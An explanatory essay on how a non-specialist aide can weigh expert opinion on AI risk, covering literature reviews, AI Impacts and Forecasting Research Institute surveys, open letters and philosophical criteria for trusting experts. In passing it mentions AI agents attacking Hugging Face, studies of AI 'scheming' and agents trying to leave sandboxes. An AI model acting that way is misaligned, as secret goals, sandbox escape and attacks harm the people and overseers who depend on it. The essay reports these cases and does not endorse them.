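The search produced 2,666 papers. Following references outward from eleven influential papers, a method called snowball sampling, added another 117. Reading the candidates narrowed them to 383.

The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review concerned noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail because someone mislabelled the training data. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, such as what an AI agent would do if it could modify its own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research continues a long engineering tradition and that people should not equate it with existential risk. The first claim is well supported. But a search for "robust" will find a lot of work on robustness,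 even after screening removes papers that show no concern with safety. They acknowledge that they missed the forums and most preprints, where much of the argument about existential risk takes place.

In a follow-up study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, which is mostly about present harms such as discrimination. The ethics papers were easy to collect because the field has two main conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with the 383 papers from their earlier study and added papers from 35 organisations, including laboratories, and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary metadata.

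In this larger collection, the most common safety topic was badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. Instrumental goals, the subject of the prediction that most of Field's respondents barely knew, were among the most frequent topics in the monitoring category. Some of the change may come from newer papers and revised categories, but it suggests that a map of the literature depends heavily on whether it includes material from the laboratories' websites. Safety and ethics papers also shared concerns, such as how to explain a model's decisions and how to test it fairly. Their abstracts have grown more similar over time, though this may be because AI writing tools are making all abstracts more alike.

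AI safety and AI ethics researchers share some topics but mostly write papers with others on their own side. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model checked the matches, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5 percent counted as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one side.

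The 83.1 percent figure probably makes the divide look sharper than it is. The same keyword method classed 51 percent of these authors as mixed, but the separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) combine to give exactly 83.1 only if every collaborator belongs to one of two groups. The calculation must therefore have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If it left them out, the result describes only people who had already picked a side. If it assigned them, some of the "insular" collaborations were between people who do both kinds of work. The divide is still real, because the same figures imply that only about half of the collaborations would stay within a group if authors ignored the labels.

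Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two sides. If the aide has time for one phone call, someone who wrote one of those papers would be a good choice. If she wants to check the keywords first, the preprint points to an appendix that lists them, and the conference version links to Roytburg and Miller's code and data.

Other boundaries, such as the one between universities and companies, seem easier to cross. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a 2026 sociology conference, describes safety researchers with mixed credentials who connect the two.

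None of these three maps includes the forums. Roytburg and Miller excluded even preprints, partly because they lacked peer review and partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. Including both papers and forum posts is possible, since Kirchner and colleagues had already combined them in one corpus in 2022.

### One question, three searches

A non-specialist who searches only for "AI safety", using Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method, will find mostly engineering and a field that seems to agree that safety matters. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, gives the same impression. It described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, and 68 percent of respondents wanted the field to give it more priority. A similar survey in 2016 found 47 percent, though different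 definitions may explain part of the rise. Few people would oppose making software more trustworthy, so this result is almost no evidence of how many respondents fear extinction.

Researchers who use the word "alignment" may not share a goal, so a non-specialist who saw only how often the word appears might overestimate their agreement. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports a search of 37,260 abstracts in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. The search found 1,089 candidates with at least two matching keywords. Annotators read 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment and the rest, more than a third, were about something else. The final survey covered the 281 that dealt with text and had a social side. The annotators used the label "underspecified" for abstracts that did not make clear what a system should be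 aligned with.

If the aide searched for "existential risk", she would find much of what the first search missed. An abstract arguing that artificial superintelligence could end humanity, without using any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", would meet the first condition of the 2023 database search but fail the second, so the screeners would never see it. A paper on training robust image classifiers with mislabelled data meets all three conditions. Searching for "existential risk" would reverse that outcome. The aide would find the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the forum writers who argue about such books. Most of these writers would take the danger seriously, largely because people who don't take it seriously rarely write about it. Krueger says most academics until recently dismissed this community as "very fringe", and few of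 them will have published a paper saying so.

These searches cover different archives and years, so their totals cannot be used to tell which field is biggest. The results do show that the aide could honestly report three different states of opinion to her committee, depending on which of three search terms she chose.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. By that definition, work on biased algorithms and privacy breaches counts as much as work on AI-assisted terrorism or systems that escape control. They say many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked, but in practice often treat the field as being about future catastrophes or as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broader definition would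 make people judge each project on its merits. It would also change who gets invited to speak, because the boundaries of a field help determine whom the public treats as its experts.

That is a good argument about which research deserves attention, but it is less helpful for counting opinions on one particular risk. Someone who has spent ten years on bias in hiring software is a safety expert by this definition, but may have thought no harder about human extinction than the aide has. If she adopts the broad definition, she has to check what each expert works on before counting that person's view.

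### What goes unwritten

Even a search of every database and forum would miss what researchers know but have not written down. Four kinds of unwritten knowledge matter here, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Researchers often abandon an approach without withdrawing the papers that recommended it. Transformer mentions that Google DeepMind had just announced a retreat from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. A reader of DeepMind's older papers on the subject would not learn this from them. DeepMind at least announced the change, whereas a small team that moves on may leave no public record of having done so.

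Companies may keep results confidential because publishing them would be embarrassing or would help a competitor. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most of their comments were about appearances, and that people avoided whole projects because they doubted they could get permission to publish. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, such a company's publications make its systems look safer than its staff believe they are. But the first source is anonymous, and neither names a result that OpenAI suppressed.

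Private doubts are harder to document because publishing a doubt makes it public. Ahmed recalls people who wore effective altruism merchandise while telling her that they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. Their doubt was about belonging, and it is little evidence of whether they thought AI was dangerous. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) went further, using a standard list of questions in open-ended interviews with people in the field, partly to capture ideas that were too vague or intuitive for earlier surveys. This suggests that even a questionnaire designed for insiders can miss some of what they think.

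No clear example has turned up in AI risk of an objection that experts considered too obvious to publish. The closest is Krueger's report that some established academics see unsupported claims on LessWrong, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and conclude that the writers are confident because they know so little. Clapham's readers reacted to his paper in much the same way. Krueger records that these academics were unimpressed, but the aide needs to know what their objection was.

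### Is the field too closed?

Critics say that most discussion of AI risk now comes from a small group of like-minded people who talk mostly to one another. Transformer describes safety researchers and their funders as living and working close together in London and around San Francisco, where friends, colleagues and partners may all belong to the same circle. Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism a little more credible, since publications seldom gain by criticising their funders.

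One group of scientists compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, to studies fifty years ago in which researchers read too much into the behaviour of apes that had learned signs. They say most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. The critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods.

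Defenders of the forums point to their speed and quality of discussion. Transformer grants both, saying that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have detailed, good-faith exchanges that traditional venues rarely offer. Journals are not neutral either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced *First Monday*'s special issue on the culture of AI safety. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, sending everything to a conference would replace the forums' blind spots with different ones.

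The case for speed is strong, because three months is a long time when companies release new models so often. The case for openness is only partly convincing. Anyone can read the forums, and Krueger published his unflattering list on LessWrong itself. But an author needs the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and specialists in other fields, who are best placed to notice a reinvented method, have little reason to visit. Nobody seems to have made a proper comparison by putting the same papers through both systems and counting the errors each one caught. Until someone does, the aide should read the comments under a forum post as carefully as the post, and check whether any come from outside the circle.

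## Reading agreement from paper counts, surveys and open letters

The committee will probably ask the aide how many experts think AI is dangerous. She could count the papers on each side, look for a survey, or see who has signed an open letter. Each gives her a number, but the number means little until she knows who was left out and exactly what the people counted agreed to.

### Counting papers

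The best-known paper count comes from climate science. For *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched "global climate change" or "global warming" and sorted them by their position on whether humans are causing the warming. They found that 66.4 percent of the abstracts took no position, 32.6 percent endorsed the idea, 0.7 percent rejected it, and 0.3 percent were uncertain.

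The study's famous figure of 97.1 percent is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. Out of every 1,000 abstracts, about 336 took a position, counting uncertainty as a position, and 326 endorsed human-caused warming. That is about 97 percent of the abstracts that took a position, but 32.6 percent of all the abstracts. Cook and colleagues gave the figure as 98.2 percent on a conference poster, probably because they had left out the few uncertain abstracts, which by itself would raise the result to about 98 percent.

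The main criticism is that the team got its consensus by discarding two thirds of the evidence. Cook and colleagues had a good reply, because they had also invited authors to rate their own papers. By the authors' ratings, only 35.5 percent of papers took no position, and 97.2 percent of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Many abstracts therefore stated no position only because they were short. The check covers only authors who chose to reply, and some sceptics may have declined because they distrusted the team, but a large number would have had to decline to change the result.

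Critics also objected to what the team counted as an endorsement. In the team's data file, they found only 41 abstracts, 0.3 percent of the sample, that they accepted as saying humans have caused most of the recent warming. This is a fair point about what the 97.1 percent figure measures, since an author can agree that humans are warming the planet without saying by how much. But 0.3 percent is a worse measure of opinion, because it counts every author who didn't mention the human share as doubting it.

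To measure agreement about AI risk by counting abstracts, a reader would first need a claim to sort them by. Climate scientists were reporting findings about warming that had already happened, whereas "AI could cause human extinction" is a forecast, and one so weak that few people would reject it. "AI will probably cause human extinction" is too strong, because someone who puts the chance at 10 percent would reject it despite being very worried. Researchers also disagree about timing and control, so no single claim covers the whole dispute.

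The abstracts with no position would be a bigger problem than they were for Cook's team. When a question is largely settled, authors often leave the answer out because they take it for granted. In an unsettled field, a researcher who writes about image classifiers and doesn't mention extinction from AI may think the idea is absurd, may accept it, or may never have considered it.

### The latest survey of AI researchers

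Surveys avoid this difficulty by asking people directly. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It ran the latest in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, so the researchers answered nineteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues and calls the survey the largest of its kind at the time. That can't be true of the number of respondents, since AI Impacts had 2,778 in 2023.

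The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports the main result of an AI Impacts survey in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,489 answers was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey.

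The median and the mean of the same answers can differ widely. In an invented group of ten experts, nine put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and one puts it at 91 percent. The median, the middle answer when the answers are in order, is 1 percent. The mean is (9 × 1 + 91) ÷ 10, or 10 percent, although nobody in the group believes the chance is close to that. A reporter could truthfully use either figure, and the two would leave readers with very different impressions.

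The real answers are lopsided in the same direction, so the aide should also look at the spread. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the respondents answered 1 percent or below and a quarter answered 25 percent or above, and he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". One reader commented that 2 percent and 17 percent call for very similar policies, because in either case people should try to make the risk far smaller. This argument holds for much of the range, since even a 1 percent chance of losing everyone would be an enormous risk, but it doesn't hold for respondents who put the chance at zero.

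Compared with earlier surveys, the latest median looks like a sharp rise. The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that Grace and her co-authors developed the survey questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 5 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction, the same as in 2016. In 2023 the medians were again 5 percent, except for one version of the question, where the median was 10 percent.

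But people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few change their minds. The mean seems to have risen much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that used the 2023 question with an audience at Harvard, gives the researchers' mean answer to that question as 16.2 percent, compared with 18 percent in the latest survey.

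### People who don't reply

In 2023 AI Impacts emailed a survey to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question were 15 percent of those with working addresses. The results could misrepresent the whole group if the people who replied held different views from those who didn't, and nobody can check that directly.

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, of whom 300 are worried about catastrophe and 700 are not. If 30 percent of the worried experts and 10 percent of the others answer a survey, it gets 90 responses from the worried group and 70 from the rest. Worried experts then make up 56 percent of respondents, although they are only 30 percent of the field. The overall response rate is 16 percent, about the same as in the real survey, so a reader couldn't tell from the rate alone that worried experts were overrepresented.

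AI Impacts tried to prevent this. It offered respondents $50, and its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, but only 10.3 percent of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Her best evidence is that the median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about that subject was also 5 percent.

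This is a strong answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part, but a weaker one to the possibility that researchers who consider such forecasts worthless ignored the invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons, and only twelve gave any. Two mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common this attitude is. Some of the bias may also have lowered the survey's risk estimates, because researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply but gave higher estimates.

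Low response rates are common in surveys this large. Grace says that a more recent survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53 percent more respondents than her 2023 survey but a response rate of only 4 percent. She has an interest in the comparison, but it shows why the number of respondents is a poor guide to a survey's quality.

The aide can avoid the problem by claiming less. Half of the 1,489 people who answered the latest question put the chance at 10 percent or more. That is about 745 researchers with papers at top venues, whatever the majority who did not respond think. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and Grace gives refuting it as one of her main reasons for running the survey. The aide cannot infer from this number what most researchers believe.

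### An invited panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who predicted events unusually well in earlier tournaments. Its *Wave 2* (2025) divides the 277 experts who answered one round into 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists, and 97 research staff at think tanks. More than half of these experts came from economics or policy, whereas everyone in the AI Impacts sample had published at an AI venue.

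The institute asked its panel about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its account of the results, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, does not give the number of respondents or the response rate. Even a high response rate would not show whether the panel was representative, because the institute chose whom to invite.

Experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr gives the experts' median as 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The superforecasters' figures were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent.

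The institute also asked panellists to make forecasts assuming either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. The experts' median for 2100 was 2 percent if progress was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. The institute described this as a fivefold increase, while the Bloomberg article says that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the forecasts. Both are correct, because the institute compared the 10 percent with the forecast for slow progress, and Bloomberg compared it with the 5 percent that experts gave when they assumed nothing about speed.

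Panellists also made forecasts about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The table shows those forecasts beside the others.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the SMARTmania report, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Almost the same event | 50% |
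| Experts on the panel, in the Insider.gr article | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters on the panel, in the same article | The same event | 2.4% |
| Experts on the panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters on the panel | The same event | 70% |
| Members of the public on the panel | The same event | 35% |

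The Harvard audience gave a median answer of 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers had given to the 2023 question. Much of the difference is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime.

The definition of the event matters just as much. For the same year, 2050, the panel's experts gave 62 percent to the smaller disaster and 2 percent to the larger one. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts for the smaller disaster and a lower one for the larger, so which group looks more worried depends on the definition.

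The panel's median can be lower than the AI researchers', at 5 percent against 10, even though extinction would kill far more than the tenth of humanity specified in the panel's question. The researchers' question also covered people losing control of their future, which can happen without deaths, while the panel's covered only deaths that happened quickly and before 2100. The groups were also different. The aide cannot tell from the medians alone how much each of these differences contributed.

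Some people question whether either sample should be called "expert". In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader doubted that everyone in so broad a group could have relevant expertise. Another replied that the survey was meant to cover machine-learning researchers and had never implied that they had special knowledge of risk. The aide can avoid taking a side by reporting the result as the opinion of AI researchers, rather than calling them experts on extinction.

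### What the question asked

Small changes in wording can produce large changes in the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and separately when every occupation could be fully automated. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right.

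*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as an effect of framing. But it describes the question about tasks as asking when AI could do most professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower standard than outperforming people at everything, so a reader who relied on the description might think the gap made sense. The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

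The format of the answer can matter even more. Grace describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than when the researchers asked in the usual way. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, this has happened only once, and that respondents who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. Given her reply, AI researchers who write 10 percent probably don't mean one in a million. But if a change of format can alter some people's answers that much, it is safer to treat the medians as rough signs of worry than as measurements.

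The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" progress best described the state of AI. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute mistakenly presented as the probability of rapid progress. The figure was not a probability, because a panellist who was certain that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and one who thought that share barely more likely than not would both answer 23. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the institute corrected its report after readers complained.

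Definitions explain much of the disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they did, the median expert's likely date was 2050. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and could beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

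Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports in Romanian on a poll of 103 published researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3 percent said they thought AGI already existed. The news site Cybernews ran the poll, and its definition of AGI required only that a system do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Someone could consistently say that AGI has arrived by this definition but is decades away by the institute's.

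Agreement can be just as misleading when a question leaves out numbers. In an invented example, everyone in a group of university researchers puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2 percent, everyone in a group of company researchers puts it at 20 percent, and they all agree that "researchers should be concerned" about it. A survey would report unanimous agreement between people whose estimates differ a hundredfold. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a real gap of similar size, with estimates of 20 percent from worried participants and 0.12 percent from sceptics.

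### Open letters

An open letter is like a survey with one question and one possible answer. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explains that it kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to make this easier.

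A signature on that statement shows that an AI expert or public figure was willing to endorse the sentence in public, but not how likely they think extinction is, when it might happen, or what anyone should do about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign. A longer statement would have revealed more about the signatories' beliefs, but fewer people would have agreed with all of it.

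"Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, is more specific. Its signatories ask the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worry that AI systems may soon do most of the research on their successors, making progress too fast for anyone to control. In *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Shivam counts more than 1,100 signatories, all employees of AI companies. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

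Shivam stresses that the letter does not call for a pause or propose slowing today's models. The news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, reports that the letter calls on the government to help slow the release of the most advanced models. Someone who had read only AFP's description could easily think the signatories had endorsed a policy that they had not. The signatories also differ in how alarmed they are. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival depends on coordination, while Stephanie Chan of Google said more mildly that AI may advance faster than societies can adapt.

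The missing signatures are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign, yet on the day the letter appeared he said in a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time. Anyone who took his missing signature as opposition to slowing down would have been wrong, even if he did oppose the letter itself. Other non-signers may have disagreed with the letter, disliked its wording or never seen it.

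A list of signatories doesn't show how many people had the chance to sign, so readers can't calculate what share of them did. An open letter's 1,100 signatures would be a large majority if the organisers had approached 1,500 people, but less than 4 percent if 30,000 people had seen the letter and decided whether to sign. Critics of Cook's study could at least recalculate his percentage, because his team reported how many abstracts it had left out.

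"Pacing the Frontier" also probably overstates how widely researchers outside the companies share the concern. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier laboratories. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small to estimate percentages for the field, but this difference is a good reason not to treat company employees as representative of it.

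### What the aide can report

Paper counts can show whether published results agree on a narrow question. For example, the aide could count how many of the teams that tested whether AI agents try to leave their sandboxes saw it happen. That would help the committee judge one part of the dispute, but it would not show how many experts expect a catastrophe.

Using the AI Impacts survey, she could write: "In December 2024, half of the 1,489 AI researchers who answered put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or less. About nine in ten of those contacted did not take part." She could defend every word of this, although it is clumsier than "experts see a 10 percent chance of extinction".

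The panel is more useful for tracking whether people change their minds, because many of the same people answer repeatedly. In 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who replied cannot explain those rises, though the panel may not represent the field.

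An open letter can establish that its signatories accept a particular sentence. The aide can't turn that into a percentage, but she can use the list to choose a signatory to phone. She should also phone a colleague of that person who chose not to sign, and ask both how likely they think a catastrophe is.

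## Choosing between experts who disagree

The signatory and the colleague the aide phones may contradict each other, and she will then have to decide which to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asks in *Experts* (2001) whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people whose expertise is intellectual.

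He was partly answering John Hardwig, another philosopher, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons can still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's are good. She might find them in five places:

- the arguments the two experts make against each other
- the number of other experts who agree with each
- other experts' opinion of their competence, including their qualifications
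- their interests and biases
- their track records

The dispute among the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and LeCun is a hard test for this list. According to the academic news site The Conversation, Hinton puts the chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe would be unacceptable. LeCun said in 2026 that extinction did not worry him at all.

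### Watching them argue

In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people would be safe with an AI more intelligent than they are only if it cared about them as a mother cares about her baby. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of an approach he had been proposing for years, building systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails.

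The aide could judge this exchange directly only if she knew whether anyone can build guardrails that a very capable system could not get around. Goldman calls such statements esoteric, meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether they are true. But he thinks a novice can still learn something indirectly. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct. He puts much less weight on speed and fluency, because a good debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing the subject.

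Elizabeth Anderson gives a simple example of this check in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012). Someone who denies evolution claims that there are no fossils of transitional forms between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that lead from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A reader who knows no palaeontology can see that this doesn't answer the evidence. If the denier had wrongly said that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, he would at least have responded to it.

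LeCun passes this test, since he took up Hinton's proposal and offered his own version. Hinton passes too. The test is a good way to identify people who have stopped listening, but both men are serious, so the aide still has to judge a technical question. More argument might not help her much. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, worried and sceptical participants studied each other's case at length and hardly changed their estimates.

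### When the qualifications match

Anderson also ranks people by their qualifications. Laypeople rank lowest, then people with a science degree in an unrelated subject, then scientists with doctorates from other fields. A statistician judging the statistics in someone else's field ranks a little higher. Scientists who trained in the field rank above the statistician, followed by those who still publish in it and then those whose work their colleagues widely use. The leaders who opened up new lines of research or won the major prizes rank highest.

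The ranking is useful when the best-qualified people on one side are several steps below those on the other, as Anderson thinks they are on climate change. It doesn't help a reader choose between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who are all on the top step. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but he won it for his work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, and Bengio and LeCun are famous for their work in the same field. The prize is no evidence that he is better than they are at predicting how AI will affect society.

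The aide could break the tie by choosing a narrower field. In AI safety, Bengio ranks above LeCun, who has published little on the subject. But LeCun could reply that the field attracts people who already believe in the danger, so ranking by it would decide the dispute in advance. Goldman makes a related point about credentials. Established experts award them to trainees who have learned the methods and basic beliefs those experts accept, so a credential partly reflects agreement with the people who award it.

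The same caution applies to what experts say about one another. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* surveyed 3,367 climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists and members of the public. It found that astrophysicists judging disputes about cosmic rays were generally slower than climate scientists to dismiss someone with an unorthodox view as not an expert. So if the aide hears from a safety researcher that LeCun is no expert on risk, she will learn something about both LeCun and how safety researchers treat dissent.

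Goldman's definition of an expert causes a deeper difficulty. He requires an expert to hold a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject and to be able to apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it. All three men are clearly experts in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet show that anyone is an expert in the stronger sense on whether AI will cause human extinction.

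Anderson's other criteria concern honesty, responsibility and consensus. The table sets out what the aide could learn about each from documents alone.

| What to check | Can documents settle it? |
|---|---|
| Training, publications, citations and prizes | Yes, in an afternoon |
| Who pays the expert | Partly: employers and large grants are usually public, but private investments may not be |
| Whether the expert has invented data or copied other people's work | Only if someone has already investigated |
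| Whether the expert misstates opponents' views | Yes, if the aide reads what the opponents wrote |
| Whether the expert answers objections | Yes, if both sides wrote them down, but not whether the answers are right |
| Whether the expert submits work to peer review and shares data | Mostly, though a missing dataset may have an innocent explanation |
| Whether the expert keeps company with cranks | Only if the cranks are notorious |
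| Whether trustworthy experts agree | Yes, if good surveys or reviews exist and they do agree |

Anderson believes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply her criteria to climate change. That is plausible, since major scientific academies have published their conclusions on it, but it is less plausible for topics where the aide would have to find the surveys, notice who did not reply and decide how much agreement amounts to a consensus.

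Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement where there is no consensus. The aide can suspend judgement about which experts are right, but her committee still has to vote. A member who hears that the experts disagree may conclude that there is nothing to act on, so she should warn the committee that suspending judgement between estimates of zero and 20 percent is different from acting on the estimate of zero.

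### What each of them stands to gain

Non-specialists can often check an expert's financial interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on the economics of new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A company may pay for a study only when it expects a favourable result, so the gap does not prove that the companies' researchers distorted their findings. But a reader who knew nothing else would be right to discount the company-sponsored studies somewhat.

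Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems and depends on donors who think present systems are dangerous. LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops world models, and he would profit if investors came to share his opinion that language models are a dead end.

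If the aide considers only money, she has the most reason to discount LeCun and the least to discount Hinton. But she should check the dates before she does so. LeCun was dismissing the risk of extinction years before he had his own company, so the company cannot explain why he came to that view, although his job at Meta might have encouraged it. His new business gives him a motive to criticise language models, but that criticism is separate from his claim about extinction.

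LeCun himself argues from his opponents' interests when he warns of regulatory capture. This argument has some force against the heads of AI companies, but much less against Hinton, who no longer works for one.

Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one person's, because a novice has more trouble noticing it. Researchers who compete for funding may get used to overstating their evidence, especially to outsiders. A safety researcher paid by people worried about AI has a reason to find it worrying, while owning shares in an AI firm gives a company researcher a reason to find the risks manageable. If all the experts a novice consults have the same incentive, their agreement will reassure the novice more than it should.

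### Why ten experts may count as two

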